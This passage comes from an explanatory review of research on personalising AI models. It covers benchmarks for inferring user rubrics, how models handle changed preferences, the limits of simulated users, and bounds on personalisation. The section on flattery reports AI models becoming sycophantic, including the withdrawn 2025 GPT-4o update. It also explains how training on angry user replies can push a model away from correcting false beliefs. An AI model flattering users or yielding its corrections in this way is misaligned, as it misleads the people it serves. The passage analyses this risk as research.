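Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to this overlap. For example, one user's rubric included advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible in that situation. Differences in general quality may also have raised the scores. Human raters gave the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with about 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Ma and colleagues call the two sets equivalent in general quality, but the chosen responses scored higher on all three measures.

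General reward models became less accurate when given the raw profile. A planner, a separate model trained to predict the rubric from the question and the profile, worked better. Giving the reward models its predictions usually restored their accuracy and often improved it. The researchers also trained reward models for personalisation. Those with 8 billion parameters were more accurate with the profile in 12 of 15 comparisons, but results with 3 billion parameters were mixed.

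When Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Models can therefore apply a user's criteria once given them, and the difficulty is inferring them. The paper treats the gap of over 20 points as room for improvement. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because a person's earlier posts may not contain enough information to predict what they want from a new answer.

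Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They ranked six reward models by their results in best-of-16 sampling and in PPO, and compared each ranking with the one from the benchmark. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. These were higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both practical tests. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and two of the six ended with lower average scores than the untrained policy.

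### When a preference changes

Even a correct record of a user's preferences can go out of date. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. She later mentions exploring local bakeries, which makes that preference uncertain, and then says she has come to enjoy something sweet, which revises it.

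The researchers identified five ways to respond: act on the known preference, ask for missing information, check whether the preference still holds, offer options without committing to one, or adjust to the new evidence. For each of 500 conversations in five languages, three people chose the response they preferred. They chose acting on the preference 90.4% of the time when it was established, 8.5% when it was uncertain and 6.2% when the user had revised it. In the last two cases, they divided their choices fairly evenly among the more cautious responses.

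The benchmark contains 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 simulated people. In one test, a model picks from four written responses, two of which use an acceptable strategy. In the other, it writes its own response, and a jury of language models identifies its main strategy. The table shows how often eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, used an acceptable strategy on average.

| State of the preference | Picking a response | Writing a response | Gap in percentage points |
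|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 7 |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 45 |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 36 |

The drop of "35-46%" in the paper's summary is in percentage points. The models were less than half as likely to use an acceptable strategy when they wrote about an uncertain preference as when they picked a response.

Guessing explains part of the gap between recognising an acceptable response and writing one, since a model that picks at random is right half the time. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't recognise an acceptable response, an accuracy of 82.4% means that it recognises one 65% of the time, which is 28 points above its 36.9% when writing. The same correction reduces the gap for revised preferences to 19 points and removes the gap for established preferences.

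The models most often kept using the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of responses when the preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. Some of these responses also included a question or a caveat, but the researchers counted only the main strategy. The models had difficulty choosing the strategy themselves, but they could write suitable responses when the researchers told them which one to use, and they followed that instruction on 95% of turns.

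Changing the prompt did not consistently help. Adding examples of good responses improved results for revised preferences by 4.7% but reduced them for established ones by 3.4%. Giving the models an accurate history of the user's preferences had almost no effect. This suggests that better memory alone would not stop an assistant from making recommendations based on a user's old preferences.

Reinforcement learning on similar simulated conversations worked better, raising the average for four open models from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward based on the models' internal activity. A small classifier used that activity to predict which strategy the model was about to use, and the reward was higher when this matched the mix of strategies that people had preferred for that state. The average rose to 65.5%, measured on simulated people who had not appeared in training.

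### How far to trust simulated people

Simulated users are useful because researchers know exactly what they prefer and when their preferences change. Without that knowledge, Dey and colleagues could not have confidently labelled each preference as established, uncertain or revised. Real conversations seldom include a record of these changes, and users may not know exactly when their own tastes changed.

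Dey and colleagues also checked their simulations with real people more carefully than the other papers did. Human annotators picked an acceptable response 92% of the time and agreed substantially with the jury of language models, so the conversations and labels make sense to human readers. But the annotators were judging what somebody else would want, and real users might be less patient with an assistant that keeps checking. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often real preferences change, or whether people hint at those changes as clearly.

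Simulated users also tend to have simpler preferences than real ones. A person who always chooses the more honest of two responses is easier to learn from than someone who wants honesty about a business plan and comfort after a bereavement. Simulations are therefore good at exposing failures, because a method that can't learn a simple, consistent preference will probably struggle with real ones. Success in simulation is weaker evidence that a method will work for real users. Shenfeld and colleagues tested fitted user weights with only 28 volunteers, but the system learned those volunteers' preferences and the same people judged its answers.

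### Flattery and the limits of personalisation

A system that learns what pleases a user may learn to flatter them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered many users at once, and OpenAI noticed within days. A personalised system could become sycophantic towards only some users, which would be harder to spot in average ratings.

Learning from replies is especially exposed to this risk. Suppose a model corrects a user's false belief 90% of the time, and the user angrily replies that the belief is true. If the model would make the correction only 45% of the time with that reply as a hint, the training signal for the correction is log(0.45/0.90), or about −0.69, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe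 behaviour. They suggest that adding principles to the hint might help the model select which feedback to follow.

The effects measured so far are smaller than in this example. OpenAI had linked memory to sycophancy only in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training models towards values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement only slightly, though their experiment tested shared values, not individual profiles. The risk probably depends on what a system remembers. If it remembers that a user distrusts vaccines, it could flatter them by agreeing, but remembering that they like short answers gives it little opportunity for flattery.

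In *Personalisation within Bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that users should be free to adapt a model only within limits set by governments and companies. Nobody could override the government limits, but companies could add their own. They accept that personalisation can make models more useful and give users more control, but they worry that without limits it could reinforce users' biases, make them dependent on the model and deepen political divisions.

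Removing unacceptable answers before ranking the rest is a safer way to enforce such limits than penalising them, because no preference can then outweigh the limit. With REAR, a developer could subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that contains a dangerous falsehood, but the penalty might be too small. In the example of the maths student, the preferred answer won by 94 points, so a penalty of 10 or 20 would have made no difference. Both methods rely on a checker that recognises dangerous falsehoods.

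Defenders of user autonomy can reply that adults already choose newspapers, friends and advisers that share their outlook. A company that refuses to adapt its model also isn't neutral, because it gives everyone the same default. In the five-country survey of values, that default was more secular than many people's preferences. On this view, a religious user who asks for advice that reflects their faith is correcting the developer's bias.

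This reply is strongest for matters of taste, belief and personal life. It is weaker when an answer could harm someone else, or when the user wants a true answer to a factual question. It also depends on the user having chosen the preference. A user who writes "be encouraging" in their settings has chosen it and can delete it, but one whose assistant has become more flattering because they replied warmly to praise did not choose that change and may not know it happened. Respect for autonomy therefore supports letting users see and correct what a system has learned about them. This is fairly easy when the preference is a sentence in a prompt, and much harder when it is a small change to millions of weights.
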